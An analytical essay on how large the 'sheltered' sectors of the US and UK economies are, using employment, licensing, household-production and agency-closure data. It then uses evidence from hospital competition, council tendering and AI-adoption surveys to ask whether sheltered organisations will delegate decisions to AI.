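American charities provided 12.8 million jobs in 2022, or 9.9 percent of private employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) produced the figures in its *Nonprofit Sector Research Data* by matching employers' unemployment insurance records with the IRS list of organisations exempt under section 501(c)(3). That section covers private universities and nonprofit hospitals as well as food banks. The count omits other tax-exempt organisations, and BLS doesn't plan to update it until 2029.

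Charities' share of private jobs seems to rise when the economy is weak. It rose from 9.2 percent in 2007 to 10.5 percent in 2010, and from 10.2 percent in 2019 to 10.5 percent in 2020. Charities cut 4.5 percent of their jobs in 2020, so other private employers must have cut a larger percentage of theirs.

### A combined count for the United States

Adding all government workers, licence holders and charity jobs gives 69.4 million, or 43 percent of American workers. This is too high because about 37 percent of government workers, or 8 million people, hold a licence and are counted twice, as are an unknown number of licensed charity staff.

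The BLS table for 2024 lists licence holders separately for government, private employees and the self-employed, which solves the larger problem. One can take all 21.8 million government workers, whether or not they hold a licence, and add only the licence holders outside government:

government workers: 21.8 million  
licensed private employees: 18.9% of 129.6 million = 24.5 million  
licensed self-employed: 23.9% of 9.9 million = 2.4 million  
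total: about 48.6 million, allowing for rounding

That is 30 percent of the 161.3 million people in work. Applying the 2024 licence shares to BLS employment figures for 2025 gives 49.1 million, also 30 percent.

Adding all 12.8 million charity jobs would bring the total to 61.4 million, or 38 percent. This is an upper bound, because some charity staff hold licences and are already counted, though the charity data don't record how many. About 83 percent of charity jobs are in health, social care and education, where 43 percent of all workers hold a licence. If the same share of charity staff in those industries hold one, about 4.6 million are already in the total, and adding only the rest gives a more realistic figure of roughly 35 percent.

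| Who counts as sheltered | Millions | Share of US workers |
|---|---|---|
| Public administration only | 8.1 | 5% |
| All government | 21.8 | 14% |
| Government, and charities outside health and social care | 26.1 | 16% |
| Government and all charities | 34.6 | 21% |
| Government and all licence holders | 48.6 | 30% |
| The same, plus charity staff estimated to have no licence | 56.8 | 35% |
| The same, plus all charity jobs | 61.4 | 38% |

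The rows with charities combine two sources. The charity figures count jobs in 2022 from employers' records, so a person with two charity jobs appears twice. The other figures count people in 2024 from a household survey. These differences could change a total by a percentage point or so, but the choice of definition changes it by more than thirty points.

### Stricter tests

Two thirds of charity jobs are in health and social care, where for-profit employers have more jobs than charities do. According to BLS, the sector had 22.3 million jobs in 2022, with 8.5 million at charities, 2.0 million in government and 11.9 million at for-profit employers. In Texas, charities had 23 percent of the sector's private jobs. A nonprofit hospital there may receive gifts and a tax exemption, but it can still lose patients and surgeons to a nearby for-profit hospital. Leaving out health and social care lowers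 the combined government and charity share of workers from 21 to 16 percent.

Education looks more sheltered from firms. State and local governments provide 76 percent of the jobs, charities 17 percent, and for-profit schools and colleges the remaining 7 percent. However, private universities compete with one another for students and staff, and a small college with no endowment may depend on tuition almost as much as a shop depends on sales.

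Licences are a still weaker sign of shelter, because many licence holders work in competitive trades. Estate agents, lorry drivers, electricians and hairdressers may all need licences, but they still compete with others in their trade for customers. The shares in BLS's *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation* imply that about 7.5 million Americans with licences worked in sales, transport, construction, repair or personal care in 2025, slightly more than the 7.4 million licensed healthcare practitioners and technicians.

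A stricter definition includes only occupations that every state licenses and that nobody may enter without a licence. According to the Center for Jobs' summary, a study by the economists Johnson and Kleiner covered 22 such occupations, which made up 11 percent of the labour force, about half the share of workers who hold any licence. Some people in these occupations work for government, so government workers and workers in these occupations together would make up between 14 and 25 percent of all workers, compared with 30 percent on the broader definition.

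### Unpaid work at home

None of these totals includes household production. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates its value in separate accounts, and Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, describes the latest method. It treats the household as a firm that sells services to itself at market prices and makes no profit. The value of a service is then the sum of its costs:

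value of a service = labour + use of durable goods + materials.

Suppose someone spends an hour cooking dinner. The work is worth $15, the wear on the stove $1, and the ingredients $9, so the household consumes a dinner worth $25. The household added only $16 of that value, because farmers and food companies produced the ingredients.

This difference partly explains why the accounts give two very different sizes for household production. In 2024, it was 16 percent of extended GDP, which is GDP plus the value households add through unpaid work, and 30 percent of extended consumption, which also includes the ingredients. The other reason, given in BEA's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*, is that households produce only consumption services, while GDP also includes investment and government services.

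The household share varies widely by service. Households accounted for 67 percent of consumption in the category that combines home cooking with restaurants and hotels, and for 73 percent in transport, mostly by driving themselves and their families. In education, health and social care, their share was 16 percent, down from 22 percent in 2003.

The figure for care is probably too low, because the estimates of hours come from the American Time Use Survey, which records only people's main activity at any moment, with one exception. The survey separately measures time spent looking after children under 13 while doing something else. BLS's *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that adults who lived with such children did this for 5.1 hours a day in 2025. The household accounts leave this time out of care, so when a father keeps an eye on a toddler while making soup, they count the time as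 cooking.

Household production fell from 33 to 30 percent of extended consumption between 2003 and 2024. Bridgman finds little sign that families were paying firms to do their housework. The market grew mainly in services that households never produced much of, such as healthcare, and time spent on travel fell. Americans mostly kept doing household work themselves, even though they could already buy a substitute for nearly all of it.

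### Jobs, value added and hours

Government and charities employ about 21 percent of American workers but produce a smaller share of GDP. BEA's *Relation of NIPA GDP to BLS private sector current dollar output* (2026) puts general government's value added in 2024 at $3.06 trillion, or 10.4 percent of GDP, and that of nonprofit institutions at $1.55 trillion, or 5.3 percent. A firm's value added includes profits as well as wages, while government accounts record no comparable profit. BEA also counts government enterprises, which charge for what they supply, in the business sector. Households account for another 7.3 percent of GDP, which is mostly the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves and excludes unpaid housework.

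General government's share of GDP has been falling, though it rose from 12.1 percent in 2004 to 13.0 percent in 2009, when the recession had shrunk business output. Baumol's model predicts a rising share for a country that keeps public services in proportion to its other output, so it looks more like funders have held budgets down. Governments may also have bought more from contractors, whose output counts as business output.

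The sheltered sectors look much larger when measured in hours. According to BLS's *Time spent in personal care activities averaged 9.8 hours per day* (2026), Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 3.32 hours a day on paid work and related activities in 2025, counting weekends and people without jobs. They spent the same total time on housework, shopping and caring for others. Women averaged 3.9 hours of this unpaid work and 2.8 hours of paid work, while men averaged 2.7 hours of unpaid work and 3.8 hours of paid work.

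Half of all working time is therefore unpaid. If government and charity staff work average hours, they supply a fifth of paid hours, so the most sheltered groups (unpaid workers and these staff) do about 60 percent of the country's work. They produce only about 29 percent of extended GDP, largely because the accounts value an hour of housework at a modest wage, with little added for equipment and nothing for profit. As a result, unpaid work adds about a fifth as much value as paid work in roughly the same number of hours.

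Among paid workers alone, counting hours instead of people makes little difference. In BLS's *People at work in nonagricultural industries by class of worker*, public administration staff worked 40.6 hours a week in 2025, compared with an average of 38.2. Counting hours therefore raises their share of paid work only from about 4.9 to 5.3 percent.

### Size and decision-making power

The argument that competition will take control away from people is about decisions, which none of these measures count. Public administration employs one worker in twenty, but its staff assess everyone's taxes, grant permits and decide who receives benefits. Cooking takes up far more of the nation's time but gives the cook little authority beyond choosing the meal. A national benefits agency that let AI decide claims without review could give it more power over people's lives than millions of families would by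 letting it plan their meals.

Employment also becomes a less informative measure of the sheltered sector's size as more work is delegated to AI. If a protected agency replaced 900 of its 1,000 officials with AI, sheltered employment would fall by 900, but the agency would still decide the same number of cases with the same legal powers and tax funding. A fall in employment could therefore mean either that sheltered organisations had shrunk relative to firms or that they had kept all their authority and delegated its use to AI.

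For households, the error can go in the opposite direction. A family might cook every meal but let an AI system choose and order the groceries. It would still report most of its unpaid hours in a time-use survey, even though it had given up many of the buying decisions that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, help people steer the economy.

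## Closure records and experiments with competition

Employment figures measure how many people work in sheltered organisations, but not how well shelter has protected those organisations. There is a long record of research on this from before AI. Political scientists have counted how often government agencies end and examined why, and economists have studied what public and charitable bodies did when rivals appeared.

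### How often government agencies end

Much of the belief that government agencies last forever comes from *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, a 1976 book by the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman. Kaufman listed 175 units of the US federal government that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them still existed in 1973. He estimated that about 28 in every 10,000 agencies closed each year, roughly half the rate at which American businesses failed over the same period.

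Kaufman's method made agencies look more durable than they were. A body founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 does not appear in either of the years he compared, so his count misses short-lived agencies. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) note in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* that Kaufman called the work a pilot study and admitted the bias. They add that his list consisted largely of bodies performing core state functions, which governments have the least reason to close.

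Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory and research bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 percent, although the article gives 62. Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, many of the staff may have kept their jobs.

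Later studies also found high totals, but not all of them counted the same thing. Boin and colleagues traced the 63 bodies set up in Franklin Roosevelt's first term and counted mergers and splits as endings. In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) used a similarly broad definition of an ending for 723 British bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied Britain's executive agencies, which deliver services under a minister's direction, in *The Politics of Agency Death*. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) reviewed twelve such studies in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* and concluded that their results cannot be added up. In *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, Glor (2013) collected figures for other countries, including Germany.

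| Population | What counted as an ending | Share that ended |
|---|---|---|
| US federal units of 1923, checked in 1973 (Kaufman) | Complete disappearance | 15% |
| US agencies created 1946–97 (Lewis) | Abolition, or new name, location and functions together | 59% |
| New Deal bodies of 1933–36, followed to 2007 (Boin and colleagues) | Abolition, merger or split | 75% |
| UK arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 (Greasley and Hanretty) | Abolition, merger, split, reorganisation or privatisation | 58% |
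| UK executive agencies, 1989–2012 (James and colleagues) | End of the agency's governance structure | 71% |
| German federal agencies, 1949–2006 (reported by Glor) | Leaving a privately published directory, privatisation, or new name and address together | 16% |

Most of these endings were reorganisations. Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council is counted as ending in 2003, when the Horticultural Development Council took over its work. According to Glor, only one of the 24 Norwegian ministries that ended between 1947 and 2010 simply disbanded. In the largest American count, Peters and Hogwood found that 14 percent of all organisational changes between 1933 and 1982 were terminations and 49 percent were successions, in which one body replaced another. Some bodies do close outright. In 1995 a new Republican majority closed the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs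 within three months.

Kuipers and colleagues calculate annual rates by dividing the share of agencies that ended by the length of each study, which gives between 0.4 and 3.1 percent a year. This understates the rates, because most agencies in a fifty-year study did not exist for all fifty years. Lewis's data cover 6,550 agency-years, so 251 endings come to about 3.8 percent a year, three times the 1.2 percent in the review. The same calculation for the New Deal bodies gives 2.5 percent instead of 1.0.

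The crude method also makes comparisons between sectors unreliable. Glor used it to compare government, nonprofits and firms and found, to her surprise, the highest death rates in the US federal government. But the measured rate for a population observed for a century cannot exceed 1 percent a year, even if every organization in it closes soon after it is founded. Several of the private industries in her comparison were newspapers and telephone companies with long records, which limited how high their measured rates could be.

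Even in a fairer comparison, agencies look less protected than their reputation suggests. A New Deal body had slightly more than an even chance of lasting ten years. Publicly traded North American companies have about the same chance, and they too disappear more often by merger than by liquidation. In *Business Survival*, Kerin puts outright failure, meaning bankruptcy or liquidation, at under 0.5 percent of companies in a typical year, not counting the smallest. If about a fifth of the endings in Lewis's data were outright abolitions, as Peters and Hogwood's proportions imply, the rate for agencies would be around 0.8 percent a year. This estimate is weak because it combines two datasets with different definitions, but it doesn't support the idea that governments hardly ever close anything.

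### Why agencies end

The bigger difference between agencies and firms is in what causes them to close. Efficient producers are more likely to survive than inefficient ones in the same industry, which Chad Syverson, in his 2011 review of productivity research, describes as one of the field's most robust findings. But James and colleagues found that British executive agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than those that met them, and that replacement bodies performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially if the agencies were in the news.

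In the United States, Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure rose by about two thirds when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those founded by executive order. Unemployment, his measure of pressure to save money, had only a weak effect.

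This partisan pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress when 83 percent of the abolished New Deal bodies were closed. The Reagan administration promised to cut bureaucracy but closed none of them. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found no effect from a change of party, though closures were more common under right-wing governments.

It is also unclear whether a shortage of money leads governments to close agencies. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, note that closing an agency is costly and irreversible, so politicians who are short of cash might put it off. Their American data fit this, since deficits made closures less likely. In Britain, however, high public debt made closures more likely, particularly under left-wing governments.

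Poor performance sometimes contributes to an agency's closure. Britain abolished its first lottery regulator after a critical parliamentary report, a libel case and its director's resignation, but also after an election brought in a government with different plans for the lottery. Poor performance and political change are rarely easy to separate as causes. James and colleagues' result also depends on official targets, which an agency may meet while serving people badly. A failing agency can also lose its chief executive or part of its budget without closing.

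Still, an agency that kept its human caseworkers and fell behind on speed would apparently face little danger of closure for that reason alone. This protects it from the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe for firms, but not from a minister who wants the work done differently. A merger or a new statute lets that minister bring in new managers and systems, and on the evidence above, these happen every couple of decades. None of these studies records how agencies did their work before and after a reorganisation, so they can't show whether reorganising makes delegation to AI more likely.

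### Charities and other nonprofits

There is less evidence on nonprofit exit. In the studies Glor collected, 3 percent of American credit unions disappeared over ten years, and 10.6 percent of American trade associations disbanded over 83 years. The trade association figure rises to 32.7 percent if it includes mergers, absorptions and associations lost from the record. Both are membership bodies funded by subscriptions or deposits, so their exit rates are a poor guide to those of hostels or food banks.

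A study of 389 voluntary social service organisations in Toronto found that their death rate peaked at the age of five and levelled off after ten. In a 1986 article on the same organisations, Jitendra Singh, David Tucker and Robert House linked survival to outside recognition, finding that those registered as charities or listed in the community directory died less often. Such recognition depends on looking sound to funders and officials, and may have little to do with efficiency. A charity would gain it by adopting AI if funders came to regard AI as a mark of competence, and by refusing AI if they thought the opposite.

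Protection of this sort can also keep resources where few people need them. In a 2003 paper on what they called trapped capital, Henry Hansmann, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared how American hospitals responded to falling demand. For-profit hospitals shrank the quickest, followed by public and religious nonprofit hospitals, and secular nonprofits were distinctly the slowest. The money tied up in a half-empty ward could have treated patients elsewhere, though the ward may comfort the town that has it.

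### English hospitals and their neighbours

An organisation may change its methods long before it faces closure. English public hospitals are a good place to look for such changes, because they rarely close and no owner takes a profit from them, yet some have many rivals nearby and others almost none.

Simply comparing hospitals that have local competitors with those that don't would mislead. An excellent hospital may grow until its district has no room for a second, and a district with a very sick population may have several hospitals and poor results in all of them. *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (2015), by Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen, avoids this problem by using the politics of hospital closures. In England the central government decides which hospitals close, and it is afraid to close one where it might lose a parliamentary seat.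 That fear is reasonable, since in 2001 a retired doctor, Richard Taylor, unseated a government minister after campaigning against cuts to the hospital in Kidderminster.

Areas with many marginal constituencies, where the vote is close, therefore kept more hospitals than similar areas with safe seats. Because the extra hospitals stayed open for electoral reasons and not because of how well they were run, Bloom and colleagues could use the share of marginal seats nearby to predict how many rivals a hospital had, and test whether hospitals with more predicted rivals were better managed. They measured management by interviewing doctors and managers about how they tracked performance, set targets, and rewarded or dismissed staff.

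One additional rival improved the management score by about 0.4 of a standard deviation and reduced deaths after emergency heart attacks by roughly a tenth. The method fails if marginal seats improve hospitals in some other way, for instance because governments send more money there. Bloom and colleagues checked this with state secondary schools, whose closure central government doesn't control in the same way, and found no benefit from being in a marginal area.

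Critics doubt that competition between hospitals can explain fewer heart attack deaths, because people having heart attacks don't shop around. The usual reply is that heart attack survival reflects how well the whole hospital runs. Even so, it is hard to say exactly how competition from another hospital affects emergency care.

The gain from competition also depends on its rules. In the 1990s hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in a 2008 study that heart attack death rates were higher where hospitals had more competitors, but waiting times were shorter. Buyers could see waiting times but had little information on death rates, and hospitals seem to have shortened waits in ways that raised death rates. After 2006 the government fixed the price of each treatment and let patients choose where to go. Martin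 Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell faster in areas with more competition, and that spending did not rise.

Giuseppe Moscelli, Hugh Gravelle and Luigi Siciliani reported in 2021 that, under fixed prices, hospitals with more rivals gave worse care to people having hip and knee replacements. They found no such effect for heart bypass surgery, and suspected that this was because hospitals lost more money on hip and knee replacements at the fixed price.

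So a public hospital in little danger of closing will still change its methods when its income depends on attracting patients, sometimes for the better. The experiments are weaker evidence about AI, because setting targets and monitoring wards are ways of organising people, and a hospital could score highly on both while doctors made every decision. With a fixed price, competition might push hospitals towards an AI system that catches tumours earlier, because patients and their doctors could see the results. The 1990s case is a closer precedent for whether hospitals would also drop a human check that patients never see, and it gives reason to worry that they would.

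### Compulsory tendering

Britain's Conservative governments exposed routine council services to competition more directly. From 1980 councils had to invite bids for much of their building and road maintenance, and a 1988 law added refuse collection, street cleaning, catering and park upkeep. A council's own workforce could keep the work only if it beat private firms in the bidding.

Simon Domberger, Shirley Meadowcroft and David Thompson compared refuse collection in 305 councils in a 1986 article, when putting the service out to tender was still voluntary. Costs were about 22 percent lower where a private firm had won the contract, and about 17 percent lower where the council's own crews had won, than in councils that had not tendered. Most of the saving came without replacing the public workforce, because the possibility of losing the work was enough to lower costs.

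Councils that chose to tender may have had more unnecessary spending to cut than others, but Stefan Szymanski found that costs also fell once tendering became compulsory. Researchers have disagreed about how much of the saving came from better organisation and how much from lower pay or harder work. In 2010, Germà Bel, Xavier Fageda and Mildred Warner pooled studies of waste and water services from several countries and found no systematic cost advantage for private production. This fits the English result fairly well if savings depend on competition for the contract rather than on who wins it.

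For residents, a cheaper service that still empties the bins is a plain gain. Hospitals began putting cleaning out to tender in the 1980s, with less reassuring results. Veronica Toffolutti and colleagues compared 126 English hospital trusts between 2010 and 2014, and found that those with outsourced cleaning had roughly 50% more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, than those that employed their own cleaners. The trusts differed in other ways, so outsourcing may not account for the whole gap, but a hospital can easily end up paying a contractor to clean floors without making it responsible for infections.

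Tendering is the clearest case of government removing shelter on purpose, and methods changed within a few years. If a council had to put benefit claims out to tender today, it might receive a bid from a firm that used AI for most of the work, and its own staff would then have to match the price. The refuse studies don't cover such work, where mistakes are harder to detect. Anyone can see whether a crew has collected the rubbish, but a wrongly refused claim may come to light only if the claimant appeals. Plans to extend compulsory tendering to professional services such as law and finance had barely taken effect when a Labour government replaced the system in 2000.

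### Nonprofit hospitals beside for-profit ones

Public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals often serve the same American city, which allows a comparison that isn't possible in England. Mark Duggan studied a change in California's rules in the early 1990s, when the state began to pay hospitals extra if they treated a large enough share of poor patients. This made many patients insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, profitable to treat.

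Duggan (2000) found that private hospitals responded by drawing these patients away from public hospitals, while uninsured patients stayed where they were. Nonprofits did this as readily as for-profits. They mostly added the new money to their financial assets, with little sign of better care for the poor. Public hospitals hardly responded. The local governments that owned them took back the extra revenue, just as they covered losses, so managers had nothing to gain. Duggan attributed the difference to this soft budget constraint and concluded that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit managers.

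In his second paper, in 2002, he found that nonprofit hospitals in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded to the payments significantly more than nonprofits in areas with few. Their finances and the other local conditions he could measure did not explain the gap. This is evidence against counting all charities as sheltered, because two hospitals with the same legal form, tax exemption and mission statement may face quite different pressure depending on which other hospitals operate nearby.

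In a 2009 study, Jill Horwitz and Austin Nichols examined which services hospitals offered rather than which patients they sought. They sorted services by profitability, with open-heart surgery among the profitable ones and psychiatric emergency care among the unprofitable. As the for-profit share of a market rose, nonprofits there were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones. However, for-profit companies choose where to operate and tend to prefer places where profitable services are already in demand, so some of the pattern may reflect local demand rather than the influence of for-profit competitors. Duggan's design is stronger on this point because the same new payment reached every area at once.

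Both studies concern which patients and services a hospital pursues. A nonprofit might copy its neighbour's decision to perform more heart surgery but not its decision about who or what reads the scans. If AI made a service much cheaper to provide, the Californian results suggest that nonprofits would respond, and sooner where for-profits were close by.

It is less certain how nonprofit hospitals would use the savings. Horwitz and Nichols found that nonprofits in markets with many for-profits earned no higher margins than nonprofits elsewhere, although for-profit hospitals in those markets did. They took this as a sign that nonprofits aim to provide as much care as they can afford. A hospital with that aim could delegate as much work to AI as its rival does and spend the savings on keeping its psychiatric ward open.

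## Surveys of AI use in sheltered and exposed sectors

In the United States, people in sheltered organisations use AI about as much as people in exposed ones. They would use it less if organisations adopted AI mainly for fear of closing. The polling company Gallup regularly asks a random sample of employees how often they use AI at work. According to Makridis, in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, 43 percent of public-sector employees used it at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 41 percent in the private sector. Frequent use, which Gallup defines as a few times a week or more, was higher in the private sector, at 25 percent compared with 21 percent. In the public sector, 17 percent of employees used AI at all in the second quarter of 2023, and 28 percent did a year later.

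Gaps this small warrant some caution. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* puts use among all employees at 46 percent in the same quarter, which is too high to be an average of the two groups' 43 and 41 percent. The split must therefore leave out some employees who use AI more than either group, or weight the answers differently. The discrepancy is about as large as the differences between the sectors.

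*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that AI use among all employees kept rising, to 50 percent in February 2026 and 53 percent in the third quarter. These figures combine government and private employers, so they don't show whether public employees kept pace.

### Occupations and survey questions

Government has a larger share of white-collar jobs than the private sector, and office workers use AI the most. In late 2025, 40 percent of employees in finance used it frequently, compared with 19 percent in retail. An official could therefore be less likely to use AI than a bank clerk with a similar job, even if average use is as high or slightly higher in government. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of private employees work at desks and 62 percent of them use AI, while 20 percent of other workers in both sectors do. The private average is then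 41 percent. If 65 percent of public employees work at desks and 55 percent of them use AI, the public average is about 43 percent.

AI use differs far more between jobs within government than between government and firms. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, surveyed more than a thousand civil servants in twelve American states and found that one in four used generative AI. The share was 71 percent among staff at public universities and 60 percent among lecturers and professors. It ranged from 13 percent down to zero in the judiciary, social work, prisons and policing. Prison officers and social workers hardly used AI even though their decisions lack the special standing of a judge's, and much of their work takes place away from a keyboard.

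The wording of the question can affect reported AI use even more than occupation does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Foster, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 18 percent of firms, employing 32 percent of workers, used AI in at least one business function. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at almost 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and about 70 percent said that their firm used AI. Government's 43 percent looks high beside the 18 percent and low beside the 70 percent, so a comparison requires a survey that asks both sectors the same question, as Gallup's does.

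Surveys of licensed professions have the same weakness. Garewal (2026), in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*, reports that 81 percent of 1,692 doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association in early 2026 used AI professionally, up from 38 percent in 2023. Licensing, which protects doctors from outside competition, evidently did not stop them from using AI, but it is hard to tell whether it slowed them down without a matching survey of, say, engineers in software firms.

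### Officials ahead of their agencies

Many government staff can use AI even when their government has adopted little of it. The think tank ITIF (2026) published results from a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, India and Saudi Arabia. Over 70 percent used AI, but only 18 percent thought that governments were using it effectively. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the survey, which had no private-sector comparison group. The effectiveness figure is perhaps more believable than the usage figure because it is less flattering to Google's government customers, although Google might also welcome a low score because it has training and software to sell.

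Individual employees can adopt AI more easily than their agencies can. An analyst who wants help with a report can open a chatbot in a browser, and Makridis thinks this ease explains much of the rise in government use. An agency that wants AI to sort benefit claims needs a budget, a security review, access to its case files and usually a legal basis for processing them. If 430 people in an office of 1,000 use chatbots on their own initiative, a survey of employees would find 43 percent adoption, while a survey of the agency's official systems might find none.

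Private employers seem to be further along than public ones with official AI use. Makridis reports that 53 percent of private employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, against 37 percent of public employees. Part of the gap may come from poor communication, because employees can only report a strategy they have heard of. In the Hoover Institution's survey, 51 percent of civil servants didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Still, if imitation were the main influence on sheltered organisations, one would expect them to adopt strategies more often than firms do, and to publicise them.

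Manager support matters much more for frequent use than for occasional use. In public organisations that have adopted AI, 78 percent of employees with unsupportive managers use it at least sometimes, compared with 88 percent of those with supportive managers. The share who use it frequently rises from 37 to 65 percent with manager support, and in private organisations it rises from 44 to 80 percent. Managers may become supportive because their staff already use AI, so their support may not explain the gap. But the figures are consistent with the idea that convenience gets people to try AI in any sector, while the organisation has more influence over whether they use it routinely.

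The OECD concluded in 2025 that governments trail firms in adopting AI and that many government projects remain pilots. Judging by New Zealand's counts, this can change quickly. In the Government Digital Delivery Agency's 2026 *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, 59 public organisations reported 545 planned or current uses of AI, an average of about nine each. A year earlier, 70 organisations had reported 272, or about four each. Only 167 of the 545 uses were in operation, but that was roughly three times as many as the year before.

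Most of the uses in New Zealand were meant to help employees with back-office work, but more than half also supported public services directly or indirectly. A count like this gives the same weight to a tool that takes meeting minutes for one team and a system that screens every benefit claim. The most common obstacles were staff skills, cost and security. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, which draws on a programme that trained 250,000 public servants, adds that staff need help understanding how AI fits their jobs and what their employer allows. These obstacles slow adoption, but they don't reflect a decision to keep people in charge, so any protection they offer ends when they are removed.

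### Hospitals under different owners

Comparing a tax office with a bank reveals little about shelter because their work is so different. American hospitals again allow a closer comparison, since they do similar work under different kinds of owner. About two thirds of general hospitals are nonprofit, state or local governments own a fifth, and for-profit companies own the rest.

Four studies compare their use of AI. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals to count those with generative AI built into their patient record system. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) used a different 2024 survey and a stricter test, counting only hospitals that had fully integrated AI into at least one area of their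 work. It also separated out hospitals owned by private equity firms, which buy companies with investors' money and usually plan to sell them at a profit.

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) uses information from Epic, the largest supplier of patient record software, rather than hospitals' own answers. Epic identified which of its customers had installed or were installing AI note-takers by June 2025. These tools draft clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Among 2,784 hospitals using Epic, 63 percent belonged to a health system that had adopted one.

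| Measure | Government | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI in patient records, 2024 (Everson and colleagues) | 16.9% | 41.1% | 6.5% |
| AI fully integrated in at least one area, 2024, adjusted (Friebel and colleagues) | Counted with nonprofits | 32.4% | 8.8%, or 33.3% under private equity |
| AI note-taking at hospitals using Epic, 2025, adjusted (Yang and Graetz) | 45.0% | 70.2% | 28.8% |

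The adjusted figures account for differences in size, location and other characteristics. Nonprofits are well ahead of ordinary for-profit hospitals on all three measures, the opposite of what one would expect if the pursuit of profit drove adoption. Government hospitals, whose owners are the most likely to cover their losses, trail nonprofits by 24 points on the first measure and 25 on the third.

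By 2025 the gaps had narrowed. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 percent of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI and 69 percent used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient developing sepsis. The paper describes the generative AI figure as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 survey covered only AI built into patient records. On that narrower measure, use still nearly doubled, from 32 to 61 percent.

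After adjusting for many characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that nonprofit hospitals were 5 percentage points more likely than government hospitals to use generative AI and 8 points more likely to use predictive AI. For-profit hospitals did not differ measurably from government hospitals on either. Among hospitals that used AI, however, for-profits reported 4.3 fewer of the 16 listed uses than comparable government hospitals. Hospitals that used any AI reported nine uses on average.

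For-profit hospitals started late, but in 2024, 51 percent of them told surveyors that they planned to use generative AI within a year, compared with about 20 percent of the other two groups. Large chains own many for-profit hospitals, so one decision at a head office can appear in a survey as dozens of separate answers. When Friebel and colleagues accounted for joint decisions within hospital systems and for regional differences, the gap between private equity and other for-profit hospitals was no longer statistically significant. The 8.8 percent figure for other for-profit hospitals is also based on few responses. Only 105 of those 417 hospitals answered, and nine of the 105 had adopted AI.

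Ownership is a rough guide to competition. The Californian studies of Medicaid payments found that nonprofit hospitals near for-profit rivals behaved more like those rivals, so some nonprofits in these surveys are probably under heavy competitive pressure. Friebel and colleagues compared hospitals by type of owner, adjusting for how concentrated each local hospital market was, but did not estimate the effect of an additional competitor.

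Hospitals' finances explain the pattern better than their exposure to competition does. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the top fifth for operating margins were 13 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI and 11 points more likely to use generative AI. The gaps were larger for members of multi-hospital systems, at 24 and 16 points. Among the hospitals Yang and Graetz studied, adoption of AI note-takers rose from 58 percent in the least profitable quarter to 68 percent in the most profitable. This suggests that tight budgets aren't pushing hospitals towards AI, since the poorest would then be among the first to adopt it. According to research that Friebel and colleagues cite, AI often costs a hospital $2.5 million to $5 million at the start and takes 18 to 24 months to pay off, so a hospital that needs savings within a year can't easily get them from AI.

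A heavy workload seems to encourage adoption. Yang and Graetz measured workload as outpatient visits and inpatient days per staff member, and found AI note-takers in 62 percent of the least busy quarter of hospitals and 73 percent of the busiest quarter. The busiest hospitals, whatever their ownership, may simply have the most notes to write.

The slow start of for-profit hospitals doesn't refute the argument that rivals punish a firm for refusing a method that saves money. If a note-taker mainly spares doctors an evening of typing, and the financial return is uncertain, a for-profit hospital loses little by waiting, while a nonprofit with reserves can buy it because the doctors want it. If so, for-profits should move first where AI clearly raises revenue or cuts payroll costs. Friebel and colleagues found that about 4 percent of both kinds of for-profit hospital had fully integrated AI into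 operations such as billing and workforce management, compared with 7 percent of nonprofits. The difference was not statistically significant, but there is no sign that for-profits lead in these uses either.

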